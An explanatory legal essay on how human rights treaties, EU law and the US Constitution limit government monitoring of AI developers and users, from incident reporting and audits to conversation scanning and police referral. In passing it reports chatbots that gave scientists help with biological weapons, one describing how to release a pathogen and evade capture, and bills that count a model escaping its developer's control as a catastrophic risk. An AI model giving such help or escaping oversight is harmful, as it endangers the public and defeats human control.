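# Legal limits on state monitoring of AI developers and users to prevent catastrophic misuse

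## What governments want to monitor and which laws limit them

State monitoring of artificial intelligence means any duty or power that gives a government information about the companies that build AI models or the people who use them. A government could order a company to report dangerous incidents, open its files to auditors, check who its customers are or search what they type. Supporters of these measures want to prevent catastrophic misuse, meaning the deliberate use of an AI system to cause mass death or very large damage, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Human rights treaties, European Union law and the US Constitution limit these measures, some far more than others.

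Pressure for such measures grew during 2026. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that relies largely on steps such as internal and external safety audits (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. The leading proposals there include mandatory incident reporting, continuous independent evaluation of the most capable models, and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their own systems.

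### What counts as catastrophic misuse

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would set a usable threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. California had already enacted the same figures in SB 53 (2025), its law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The casualty figure is a political choice, and an earlier version of SB 53 set it at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

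The safety rules in the June draft became a separate bill in July, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Like the California law, it counts only harm from a single incident, so a thousand unrelated frauds that together cost $1 billion would fall outside it. Both also exclude information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, so a chatbot that repeats a textbook creates no catastrophic risk under either.

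All three texts define catastrophic risk, which is broader than misuse. The June draft covers a model that helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, one that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and one that escapes its developer's control. Only the weapons clause clearly involves a person who intends harm. The June wording doesn't seem to cover someone who directs a model to attack a power grid. The FRONTIER Act narrows this gap by adding cyber weapons to the list.

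Catastrophic misuse combines the draft's scale of harm with intent. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents and incompetence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, also treats malfunctions separately from malicious use. Much of the malicious use it documents is everyday crime, such as scams, blackmail and fake intimate images. These crimes are common and harmful, but they fall far below the threshold for catastrophe. The difference matters legally because courts weigh the harm a measure prevents against the harm it does to rights, so a government that justifies a power by the threat of biological weapons cannot assume that the same argument covers fraud.

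### The case for monitoring and the case against

Part of the case for monitoring is that AI development is concentrated enough for governments to find the companies involved. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, and that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Users are far more numerous, with at least 700 million people using leading AI systems every week by the end of 2025. A state that wants early notice of dangerous capabilities can question a handful of firms or try to monitor hundreds of millions of users.

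Supporters also argue that some mistakes cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, roughly what an ordinary hard drive holds. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Barnett argues that governments would then have to monitor what people run on even small clusters of chips. If that is right, supervising a few companies now could spare everyone much heavier surveillance later, though the argument weakens if dangerous models are already in circulation.

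Governments also want warning of the dangers developers discover, but developers have commercial reasons to keep what they know to themselves. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. David Relman, who has advised the US government on biological threats, tested one chatbot that described how to release a pathogen in a public transit system and avoid capture. He found the safeguards the company added afterwards insufficient, but a confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the product, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). A government that relied on public information would not know which chatbot this was. California's legislature gave a similar reason for SB 53, finding that voluntary reports were neither consistent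 nor sufficient.

It is harder to say how much a frightening answer helps anyone build a working weapon. In Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, compares making a virus to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together, and worries more about people who already have training. The same article mentions a physician whom police in Gujarat, India, arrested on suspicion of trying to extract the poison ricin for the Islamic State. Bergen (2026), a national security analyst, argues that officials in the Bush administration might have feared al-Qaeda's weapons programmes less had they known the record of earlier groups. Bergen's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with tens of thousands of followers, whose 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed just over a dozen people. That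 record predates capable AI, so it doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with a current model, but it is a reason to ask for evidence before granting monitoring powers based on a scenario.

The opposing worry is that governments would misuse this access. A state that can inspect and correct AI models can influence what hundreds of millions of people read. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* notes that Missouri's attorney general has already threatened to investigate AI companies over alleged political bias. The June bill responds to this danger by ordering a study of how officials pressure AI companies over content, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Monitoring could also extend to researchers. Barnett suggests tracking them and interviewing them regularly about their work as one way to enforce limits on AI research.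 Chatbot users are exposed too, because people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and searching those conversations comes close to searching their private thoughts.

Anderljung and Hazell support some restrictions on AI capabilities but concede that these can reduce legitimate use more than misuse. They would accept restrictions where the potential harm is high, other measures fall short and a targeted way to intervene exists. Reporting by a few large developers fits these conditions fairly well, but monitoring every user is much harder to call targeted.

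### Six measures, from reporting to police referral

Developer reporting is the least intrusive form of monitoring. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control of a model that injures someone. An incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use played a part, but it does not have to include users' names or conversations.

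The FRONTIER Act would go further with the same companies by letting a private auditor with a government licence read the largest developers' unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The government would receive only reports and, if the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, an urgent referral. In December 2026, Trahan was still reworking the bill and perhaps preparing to advance it without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

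Under a licensing system, a company must give the state its test results and security plans and wait for permission before it trains or releases a model. The state still monitors only the developer, but it can refuse permission. China's system is close to this, since companies must file security self-assessments with the Cyberspace Administration before deployment.

Identity checks are the first measure aimed at users. In a know-your-customer check, a company verifies who its customers are before it serves them, as banks do. Anderljung and Hazell suggest comparing users with lists of known scammers, potential terrorists or entities under US export restrictions. The company collects the identity documents. Depending on the design, the state receives nothing, a notice when a name matches, or the customer file on request. Even when the state receives nothing, people can no longer use the service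 anonymously.

Scanning conversations covers every user, including people nobody suspects, and lawyers call this bulk monitoring. Software checks each request or answer for signs of danger. The company can block a request without sending any data to the state. If it also stores the text, officials can ask for it later, and Anderljung and Hazell describe systems that would let police with a warrant trace a passage back to the user who generated it. Such software makes mistakes. In 2023, Anderljung and Hazell reported that an OpenAI image generator had rejected a request for an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

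Police referral is the most intrusive measure, because the company sends a named person's details and words to officers who can search a home or make an arrest. Errors that are tolerable in a filter are therefore serious here. If a system wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of 700 million weekly users, it would flag 7,000 innocent people each week. SB 53 imposes a narrower duty to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An alarming conversation does not by itself count as such an incident. Police can also demand chat records from a company on their own initiative, and the Global Network Initiative has documented such demands in the United States and Britain.

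The ranking is rough. For example, copying thousands of conversations from a company's records during an audit intrudes on more people than checking the identities of people who use one specialised biology tool.

### The four bodies of law

Lawyers call any state act that restricts a protected right an interference. Four bodies of law determine how the government must justify an interference.

| Body of law | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
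|---|---|---|
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) | The 175 states that are parties to it, including the United States; China has signed but not ratified it | The UN Human Rights Committee, which reviews states' reports and hears individual complaints against states that accept that procedure; it cannot compel a state to comply |
| European Convention on Human Rights | The 46 members of the Council of Europe, including Britain and Turkey | National courts, then the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, whose judgments bind the state concerned |
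| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | EU institutions, and the 27 member states when they implement EU law | National courts and the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which can strike down EU legislation |
| US Constitution | Federal, state and local government in the United States | US courts, with the Supreme Court at the top |

The two treaties and the Charter explicitly protect privacy and freedom of expression. The main provisions in the Constitution are the First Amendment, on speech, and the Fourth, on searches. Someone in France may be able to invoke both treaties and the Charter. An American depends in practice on the Constitution. The United States ratified the ICCPR in 1992, but the Senate declared that its rights do not take effect in US courts without further legislation, and the country has not accepted the complaints procedure.

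These laws bind governments directly, and companies only indirectly if at all. A US company that scans its users' conversations entirely by its own choice does not breach the Fourth Amendment, but a statute ordering the scanning would raise a constitutional question. Informal government pressure falls between these two cases. The Global Network Initiative warns that officials can threaten regulation or withhold benefits until a company changes its models. A user who objects to the changes may struggle to prove that the state interfered.

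A government can restrict rights in two ways. A limitation is an ordinary restriction that a state can impose at any time if it is lawful, necessary and proportionate. The rights to privacy and expression both allow limitations. A derogation is a formal, temporary suspension of some treaty obligations during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The ICCPR and the European Convention permit derogations, but neither allows them from the ban on torture, and the ICCPR also rules them out for freedom of thought. The EU Charter has no derogation clause of its own, and the US Constitution has no general one. A treaty right stays in force until a government formally suspends it, so it was not a derogation when Senator Bernie Sanders said in December 2026 that AI development should be considered a national emergency.

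Companies can invoke some of these rights, but their protection is usually weaker than an individual's. The ICCPR protects individuals, so a company cannot complain to the Human Rights Committee on its own behalf. The European Court of Human Rights does hear complaints from companies, but it accepted in *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992) that states may intrude further on business premises than on homes. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a case about reports demanded by a federal agency, that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals. Speech is the main exception, since the First Amendment gives companies strong protection against censorship and against some orders to publish.

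Users keep their own privacy rights even though the developer's are weaker. A government demand for a company's safety tests mainly affects the company's interests, but European courts treat a demand for conversations on the same servers as an interference with the privacy of the people who wrote them. American courts start from a less protective rule, the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company.

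## The test for any monitoring measure: legality, necessity and proportionality

Articles 17 and 19 of the ICCPR protect privacy and expression, as do Articles 8 and 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A government that wants to monitor AI developers or users faces much the same test under both treaties. It needs a clear and public law and a legitimate aim. It must also show that the measure can work, that no milder measure would work as well, and that the benefit justifies the harm to rights.

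Articles 8, 10 and 19 each list the aims for which a state may restrict the right, but Article 17 has no list and bans only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy. In a 2014 report on digital privacy, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights interpreted those words as requiring legality, necessity and proportionality. The EU Charter has a similar test, which the EU Court of Justice applied step by step in 2014 when it struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store records of everyone's communications. As *New Data Security Requirements and the Proceduralization of Mass Surveillance Law* (2025) recounts, the judges allowed EU lawmakers less discretion than usual because the interference was so serious.

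Much of the detail comes from two documents that do not bind states as a treaty does. General Comment 34 (2011) explains how the United Nations Human Rights Committee interprets Article 19. The *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation of Provisions* (1984), which legal experts drafted and the United Nations published, cover restrictions across the ICCPR.

### A clear and public law

Under General Comment 34, a rule counts as law only if people can read it, it is precise enough for them to adjust their conduct, and it does not give officials unlimited discretion. The High Commissioner concluded that secret rules and secret interpretations, even a judge's, do not count as law. A surveillance law should specify whom officials may monitor, in what circumstances, with whose approval and for how long, and what they must do with the data.

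A minister's private request that an AI company hand over worrying conversations fails the first test, legality, however good the reason. The Global Network Initiative notes that governments often find it harder to show legality when they act informally.

A law can use general terms. In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), a case about secret surveillance, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Hungarian law could refer to "terrorist acts" without listing every situation the term covered. But the court objected to the phrase "range of persons", which let police target people without showing any link between them and a threat. By the same reasoning, a law that authorised monitoring to stop people building biological weapons would probably be clear enough about its purpose. A duty to monitor "suspicious users" would have the same defect as the Hungarian law, because it would not require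 a link between those users and a threat.

### A legitimate aim

Preventing mass death is a legitimate aim, but a government must still fit it under one of the grounds the article lists. The Siracusa Principles define "national security" narrowly. It covers the use or threat of force against a nation's existence, territory or political independence, and excludes local or relatively isolated threats. An attack that killed 51 people would pass the casualty threshold in California's SB 53 but might not endanger the nation.

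Such an attack fits better under public safety, which the Principles define as protection against danger to people's lives and bodies or serious damage to their property. Articles 8 and 10 of the Convention list public safety, but Article 19 of the ICCPR does not. A state that restricted what chatbots may tell people about pathogens would have to invoke public order or public health under Article 19. Under the Principles, public health can justify only measures specifically meant to prevent disease or injury or to care for the sick.

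European judges rarely reject a government's stated aim. *National Security as Exception* (Duroy and Scheinin, 2026) cites the European Court of Human Rights' guide to its case law, according to which the court "invariably" accepts the fight against terrorism as a legitimate aim.

A state may apply a restriction only for the purpose that justified it, and this limit matters more once officials hold the data. If a government collects chat records to find people who are building weapons, it cannot assume that it may also search them for tax fraud. The High Commissioner warned that surveillance that is necessary for one aim may not be necessary for another. Safety checks on developers can also serve a second purpose. In China, according to the Global Network Initiative, mandatory risk assessments may require developers to censor lawful expression so that their models comply with "core socialist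 values".

### A measure that works, and no milder alternative

The High Commissioner requires a state to show that a measure has "some chance" of achieving its goal, which is easy to meet. Scanning chatbot conversations for requests for help with pathogens would pass if some would-be attackers use chatbots that the state can monitor, and it is unlikely that all of them run open models on their own machines instead.

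The state must then choose the least intrusive measure that can achieve its aim. General Comment 34 gives the example of a government that banned commercial advertising in one language to protect speakers of another. The Committee found the ban unnecessary because the government could have protected those speakers without restricting expression.

Courts outside the two treaties reason similarly. In *Mara'abe v. The Prime Minister of Israel* (2005), the Supreme Court of Israel accepted that the military had a security reason for building a barrier around the settlement of Alfei Menashe. It rejected the route because nobody had examined the details of an alternative that would keep residents of the settlement safe with less injury to Palestinian villagers. A government that proposed to scan every conversation without first studying audits or targeted warrants would be open to the same objection.

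The necessity test settles fewer disputes than it seems to, because a milder measure counts as an alternative only if it achieves the same aim. If the aim is to make catastrophic misuse much less likely, audits alone might be enough. But if the aim is to stop every attack the state could possibly stop, audits cannot replace scanning, because scanning might catch someone the auditors missed. A government can therefore defend an intrusive measure by stating its aim ambitiously. Judges then have to decide whether the extra protection justifies the extra intrusion.

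### The balance and the burden of proof

Duroy and Scheinin argue that, to strike that balance, a court should estimate a measure's benefit and its harm to rights, then compare the two. The benefit can be one the state has proved or expects on valid grounds. The harm includes the effect on people who have done nothing wrong. The High Commissioner makes this point with the image of a needle in a haystack, saying that a court has to consider what the search does to the hay as well as whether the programme aims at the needles.

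The Human Rights Committee holds that no restriction may impair the essence of a right, so a measure that does is unlawful without any weighing of its benefits. Lawyers disagree about what belongs to the essence of privacy. Duroy and Scheinin include intimate thoughts, health and relationships with family, doctors or lawyers, at least where the state monitors people without individual suspicion. On that view, scanning everyone's chatbot conversations would be unlawful whatever harm it prevented, a conclusion few governments would accept.

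The state carries the burden of proof throughout. When it restricts expression, paragraph 35 of General Comment 34 requires it to specify the threat and establish "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". The Committee took the rule from *Shin v. Republic of Korea*, a complaint by an artist whom South Korea had convicted over a painting. The connection is obvious for a chatbot's instructions for spreading a pathogen, but much weaker for a published study of how well models answer biology questions. The Global Network Initiative considers the connection especially hard to establish for controls on computing infrastructure, because they affect expression only indirectly.

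Paragraph 35 concerns the link between words and danger, and does not seem to require that an attack be imminent. The Siracusa Principles require an actual or imminent danger only when a state formally suspends rights. Paragraph 35 also does not apply directly to privacy, for which the High Commissioner requires a measure to be necessary and proportionate to "the specific risk being addressed". Scanning conversations would have to meet both standards, because it intrudes on privacy and may also deter people from writing things they expect officials to read.

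The Strasbourg court allows states some latitude, which it calls a margin of appreciation, in choosing how to protect national security. The Human Rights Committee allows no such margin when it judges restrictions on expression, so the court could uphold a restriction that the Committee rejects.

### Strict necessity for secret surveillance

European courts have applied a stricter standard when a state watches people in secret. The leading example is *Szabó and Vissy*, which concerned TEK, an anti-terrorism police unit that Hungary set up in 2011 with powers to search homes secretly, open letters and record electronic communications. TEK needed a judge's permission to use these powers when investigating particular crimes, but only the justice minister's when gathering intelligence to prevent terrorism or rescue Hungarians abroad. The minister could authorise 90 days of surveillance and extend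 it by another 90, but had no right to know what TEK had found so far.

Máté Szabó and Beatrix Vissy worked for a watchdog organisation that criticised the Hungarian government. They had no proof that TEK, Hungary's anti-terrorism police, had ever watched them. The European Court of Human Rights heard their complaint anyway, because the law affected everyone who used communication systems and gave people no independent body to complain to. Users of a chatbot might therefore be able to challenge a secret scanning law there without proving that the system had flagged them.

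The judges unanimously found that Hungary had violated Article 8. They held that secret surveillance must be strictly necessary both to safeguard democratic institutions in general and to obtain vital intelligence in the individual operation. A government can argue the first point once for an entire programme, but it must argue the second for each operation, with facts about the people it wants to watch.

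Hungarian law did not require those facts. TEK had to give the minister reasons, but did not have to supply evidence or show individual suspicion. The court thought that without these, nobody could judge whether the surveillance was proportionate. It also held that a politician could not provide the necessary check, which should normally fall to a judge. In urgent cases, Hungarian law let the head of a service alone authorise surveillance for up to 72 hours, and the court considered this sufficient as long as someone reviewed the decision afterwards.

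In his separate opinion in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary*, Judge Pinto de Albuquerque agreed with the result but objected that the court had inconsistently combined a very strict test of necessity with a loose test of suspicion. He thought "individual suspicion" could mean almost anything, unlike the "reasonable suspicion" that the court had required in a Russian case a month earlier. Just Security's *The European Court of Human Rights Constrains Mass Surveillance (Again)* replied that he had exaggerated the difference, and predicted that the court would probably go on to outlaw mass surveillance.

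That prediction proved wrong in 2021, when the court's Grand Chamber accepted in cases against Britain and Sweden that states may intercept communications in bulk if they adopt enough safeguards. Grand Chamber rulings carry more weight than the chamber judgment in *Szabó*. Duroy and Scheinin argue that the judges in effect stopped asking whether such surveillance was necessary and checked only whether the law contained the right procedures. They also suspect a double standard, since the court examines Russia and Hungary far more sceptically than Western European states. The court's defenders see its approach as proper deference to national authorities.

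Strict scrutiny has survived in some cases. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the court found that a law requiring companies to store all users' internet communications, give the security services direct access and decrypt messages impaired the very essence of privacy. But the judges also cited inadequate safeguards, so a better-drafted law might still pass. The EU Court of Justice has moved in the other direction, and in 2020 it allowed general storage of communications records where a state faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable".

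In March 2023, almost seven years after the judgment became final, a Council of Europe committee expressed its "deepest concern" that Hungary had still not brought its law into line, according to Daily News Hungary's *Severe problems found in Hungary concerning secret surveillance*.

### When the harm is improbable but enormous

None of these rules sets a minimum probability. A court can examine the record of past terrorism, but nobody has yet killed a million people with the help of an AI system, so a government that wants to prevent this has to rely on forecasts.

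One way to compare an unlikely disaster with a common one is to multiply the number of deaths by the probability. Suppose that AI-assisted attackers have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing one million people, which amounts to 100 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that auditing developers would prevent 30 of these deaths, and that scanning every user's conversations would prevent 5 more. In the second column below, the annual chance is 1 in 100 and each measure prevents the same share of deaths. These figures are invented.

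| Expected deaths a year | Chance of 1 in 10,000 | Chance of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| With no monitoring | 100 | 10,000 |
| Prevented by audits | 30 | 3,000 |
| Prevented by adding scanning | 5 | 500 |
| Remaining | 65 | 6,500 |

Audits and scanning together prevent 35 expected deaths, but audits account for 30 of them, and a state can use audits without reading anyone's conversations. The case for scanning therefore rests on the other 5, though its supporters are likely to cite all 35 or the million deaths. If the state scanned the conversations of 700 million people, it would search those of 140 million for each expected death it prevented. At the higher probability, this falls to 1.4 million. Many people who would reject scanning at 140 million might accept it at 1.4 million.

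The annual risk therefore matters a great deal, but only if scanning prevents deaths that other measures would not. If attackers moved to models that nobody monitors, the 5 expected deaths that scanning prevents could fall to zero, and would stay at zero whether the annual risk was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. The benefit of scanning also depends on which measures are counted first. Scanning might prevent 15 expected deaths if it were the only measure, but audits might prevent 10 of those anyway. A government that cited the 15 would then overstate the benefit threefold.

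The Supreme Court of Israel made this kind of comparison in *Beit Sourik Village Council v. The Government of Israel* (2004). It ordered the government to move sections of its West Bank barrier to spare Palestinian residents unnecessary hardship. The court was comparing possible routes, so the total benefit of a barrier could not justify every section.

Judges do not use a formula like the one in the table, and they would struggle to. No treaty sets how much privacy may be given up to save a life, and courts won't soon be able to work out the probabilities from experience. Ten years without an attack would be only weak evidence of whether the annual risk was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, because the chance of such a decade would be 99.9% at the lower risk and still about 90% at the higher one.

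Courts ask governments for evidence and reasons, including what the threat is, why officials believe in it and what the measure would contribute. Governments have found that contribution hard to show even for terrorism. Duroy and Scheinin examined six short, censored case descriptions that a British government reviewer published in 2015 to show the value of bulk interception. They conclude that in at least four of them, investigators used the data to follow up a suspicion they already had. The cases are therefore weak support for a programme that affects millions of people, though bulk interception may still sometimes find an unknown attacker.

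Those who favour early action reply that the severity of a harm can justify acting on incomplete evidence. Reliable statistics on AI-assisted pandemics would exist only after several had occurred. The law leaves some room for this argument. The EU court accepts threats that are foreseeable but not yet present, and the High Commissioner says that quite intrusive surveillance may be lawful when the aim is legitimate and the safeguards are appropriate. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. Developers' own safety tests, such as the 2025 results on biological weapons, can also count as evidence, even if no attack has occurred.

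Critics answer that if severity were enough without evidence, it would justify any measure. A one in ten million chance of a billion deaths also comes to 100 expected deaths a year, and nobody can tell whether so small a probability is real or made up. If the state may scan chatbot conversations for that reason, it could also open letters and search homes. Monitoring also carries a small risk of enormous harm, and anyone who counts the small risk of a pandemic should count this one too. In *Szabó and Vissy*, the judges warned that secret surveillance could destroy democracy in the name of defending it. They also quoted a European Parliament resolution on the danger that a future regime would misuse the surveillance infrastructure.

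The argument from severity is much stronger for audits than for scanning. Audits affect a few companies, and a legislature can end them without leaving an archive of private conversations. Audits also produce some of the missing evidence. If auditors found that novices were getting usable help with weapons from monitored chatbots, a government could show a court why scanning might prevent more than a handful of expected deaths. If they found that the danger came mainly from models people run at home, scanning chatbots would be hard to defend, however severe the potential harm.

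## The state's duty to protect life and how far it justifies monitoring

Human rights law limits what governments may do, but it also obliges them to act. Article 6 of the ICCPR and Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights require states to protect life by law, including from killings by private individuals and from dangerous business activities. A government that wants to monitor AI can therefore argue that doing nothing would breach its obligations. This argument is fairly strong for supervising AI developers but much weaker for monitoring their users.

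The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* interprets the Article 6 duty to protect life broadly. States must take reasonable measures against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life from private persons and companies, as long as this does not burden the state disproportionately. A state can breach the duty even if nobody dies. The Committee expects governments to supervise private hospitals and transport companies, to plan where necessary for massive cyberattacks on essential services, and to keep weapons of mass destruction out of private hands. The duty also covers corporate activities that foreseeably endanger people abroad, so a country that hosts a frontier developer has obligations to people elsewhere.

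Americans cannot enforce Article 6 directly in US courts. The Supreme Court also held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution generally does not require a state to protect people from private violence.

The European Court of Human Rights has defined the duty in more detail. Under its case law, states must intervene when the authorities know that someone's life is in danger, and must regulate dangerous activities in advance.

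### The duty to intervene against a known danger

*Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a teacher named Paget-Lewis, who became obsessed with Ahmet Osman, a pupil at his London school. He photographed the boy, gave him presents and adopted his name. Staff discussed him with the police five times in the spring of 1987. Someone then repeatedly vandalised the Osmans' home and property. In December, Paget-Lewis collided with a car and reportedly told its driver that he was close to doing something terrible. The police decided to arrest him, but he disappeared. In March 1988 he shot Ahmet and killed Ahmet's father, Ali.

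The court held that the police must act if they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person from someone else's crimes. They breach Article 2 if they fail to take steps within their powers that could reasonably be expected to avoid the risk. The British government argued for a gross negligence test, which the court thought too hard to meet. The family still lost on this point. A psychiatrist had examined Paget-Lewis three times without finding any mental illness, nobody could link him to the vandalism, and the judges found no moment at which the police should have realised that he might kill.

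If all this was not enough, a single alarming conversation with a chatbot will rarely be enough either. A novelist and a poisoner may ask the same question about ricin, and neither is likely to mention a victim. In most cases the police will not have seen the conversation. In applying the words "ought to know", the court assessed what the police should have concluded from information they already had. It did not suggest that they should have searched people they had no reason to suspect.

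The duty to intervene applies to a few users. For example, if a company tells the police that a customer has bought laboratory equipment and chosen a date and a building to attack, the police have to respond. Article 2 binds states, so lawsuits over a company's own failure to warn the police raise a different question.

### The duty to regulate dangerous activities

*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a municipal rubbish tip beside a slum in Istanbul. In May 1991, an expert report commissioned by a local court warned that the tip had no protection against a methane explosion. The city council opposed a recommendation to bring the site up to standard and, the following year, an attempt to close it temporarily. The methane exploded in April 1993 and killed close relatives of the man who brought the case.

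The European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had breached its duty to intervene, because its authorities knew of the danger and did not act. It was enough that people lived near the tip, so the court didn't ask whether the authorities could have named the victims in advance. It also found that Turkey had no coherent system for supervising such sites. A state must regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, whether public or private, and make the people in charge take practical precautions. The rules must suit the level of danger and include procedures for finding faults.

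This duty applies more readily to AI developers than the duty to intervene does to AI users. A government can act before there is a suspect or a victim, and it can identify the few companies that train frontier models. The developers' own 2025 tests on biological weapons may also give it evidence comparable to the 1991 report. A government that knew of those results and still set no rules would be in a position similar to Turkey's. The analogy doesn't extend to users, because almost all of them endanger nobody by talking to a chatbot.

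The comparison with a rubbish tip is also imperfect for developers. Methane can explode without anyone intending it, but catastrophic misuse requires a person who intends to kill and can get whatever the model does not provide. A court might decide that a general-purpose model is more like a chemistry textbook than a rubbish tip full of methane. However, the UN Human Rights Committee says that states must limit the spread of lethal weapons to unauthorised people, and that danger also depends on what someone else chooses to do. This comparison is stronger when a model gives more practical help with weapons.

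The judges in *Öneryıldız* also emphasised the public's right to information about dangers. That favours publishing the results of developers' safety tests, unless this would help an attacker. But the judges added that warning the residents would not have been enough without practical measures, such as a gas-extraction system, which the city could have afforded. A law that only required AI companies to publish their risks might be inadequate for the same reason.

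### Large risks with many causes

A government could argue that its own rules would achieve little if other countries kept building dangerous models. Switzerland made a similar argument about greenhouse gases before the European Court of Human Rights in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of older women and four individual women had complained that Switzerland's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heatwaves.

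The court rejected Switzerland's argument and held that each state is responsible for its own share of the problem. A state can be held responsible if it failed to take reasonable measures that could have had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm", even without proof that the harm would not have happened but for that failure. A government may also act before it has complete data on a risk. The court found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated Article 8, partly because it had not set a quantified limit on its emissions. It did not decide whether Article 2 applied, but said that the principles under the two articles are very similar.

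This helps the case for regulating AI, but the evidence in the climate case was unusually strong. The judges relied on reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose findings none of the governments involved disputed, and on targets that states had already accepted. They therefore gave Switzerland little latitude over whether to pursue climate protection, but wide latitude over how. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gathers expert opinion on AI, but governments have not agreed how likely a catastrophe is or how far they should reduce the risk, so a court would probably leave a state wide latitude over both the goal and the means. It might step in only if the state had no serious rules.

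Such a case is also hard to bring. The four women failed because they could not show a pressing need for individual protection, and the court accepts individuals' complaints about future risks only in exceptional cases. The association succeeded under criteria the judges had designed for climate change. Someone who feared an AI-assisted pandemic would face the same obstacle, whereas secret surveillance laws are easier to challenge, as *Szabó and Vissy* showed. The court may therefore hear more complaints about excessive monitoring than about inadequate regulation.

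### The argument from precaution

Hong Kong law professors Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. They write about human extinction after people lose control of an AI system, but much of their reasoning could apply to misuse.

They first claim that the risk is real, though nobody knows its size. As evidence they cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That shows serious concern, but researchers who think such a catastrophe could happen may still consider it very unlikely. It is easier to show that the risk is real for misuse, because developers can test whether a model helps novices with weapons.

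Druzin, Boute and Ramsden also consider the precautionary principle a general principle of international law that now extends beyond the environment. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a threat of serious or irreversible damage justifies cost-effective measures even without full scientific certainty. EU courts do apply the principle to public health and consumer safety, but the evidence that it is general law worldwide is weaker. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only "a trend" towards making it part of customary law, which binds states without a treaty. A World Trade Organization panel had found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law.

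Even if the precautionary principle covers AI, it may permit states to regulate without requiring them to. The jurist James Crawford described it as a justification for acting before the evidence is clear. The professors prefer a stronger reading, citing the 2024 climate change opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which held that states "must apply the precautionary approach" to marine pollution from greenhouse gases. They would also like developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, but they concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined to infer such a reversal in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills.

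Critics of precaution object that it ignores the downsides of caution. John McGinnis, a legal scholar, argues that AI's benefits are certain and its existential dangers speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, has warned that a strong precautionary principle can forbid both action and inaction, since each carries risks. He nevertheless accepts a wide margin of safety against catastrophic dangers whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments choose the least burdensome effective response. That condition favors inspecting a few developers over scanning everyone's conversations, which would intrude far more on privacy.

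*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* relies on the right to life to turn precaution into a human rights obligation. The paper cites General Comment 36, but the Committee mentions the precautionary approach only in its paragraph on the environment, and merely asks states to pay it "due regard". The paper also cites a complaint against Australia in which the Committee considered threats from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead but found no violation of the right to life. It also relies on *Öneryıldız*, where experts had identified the danger two years before the explosion and knew how to prevent it. None of these authorities establishes a duty to regulate a technology because experts disagree about whether it could end humanity.

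It is easier to defend the narrower conclusion that states probably have to regulate frontier developers where tests show that their models could help people kill on a large scale. That threat is reasonably foreseeable, so the conclusion follows from the ordinary duty to protect life and does not depend on the status of the precautionary principle. The professors deliberately leave open what form regulation should take, so even their broader argument does not show that a state must monitor users.

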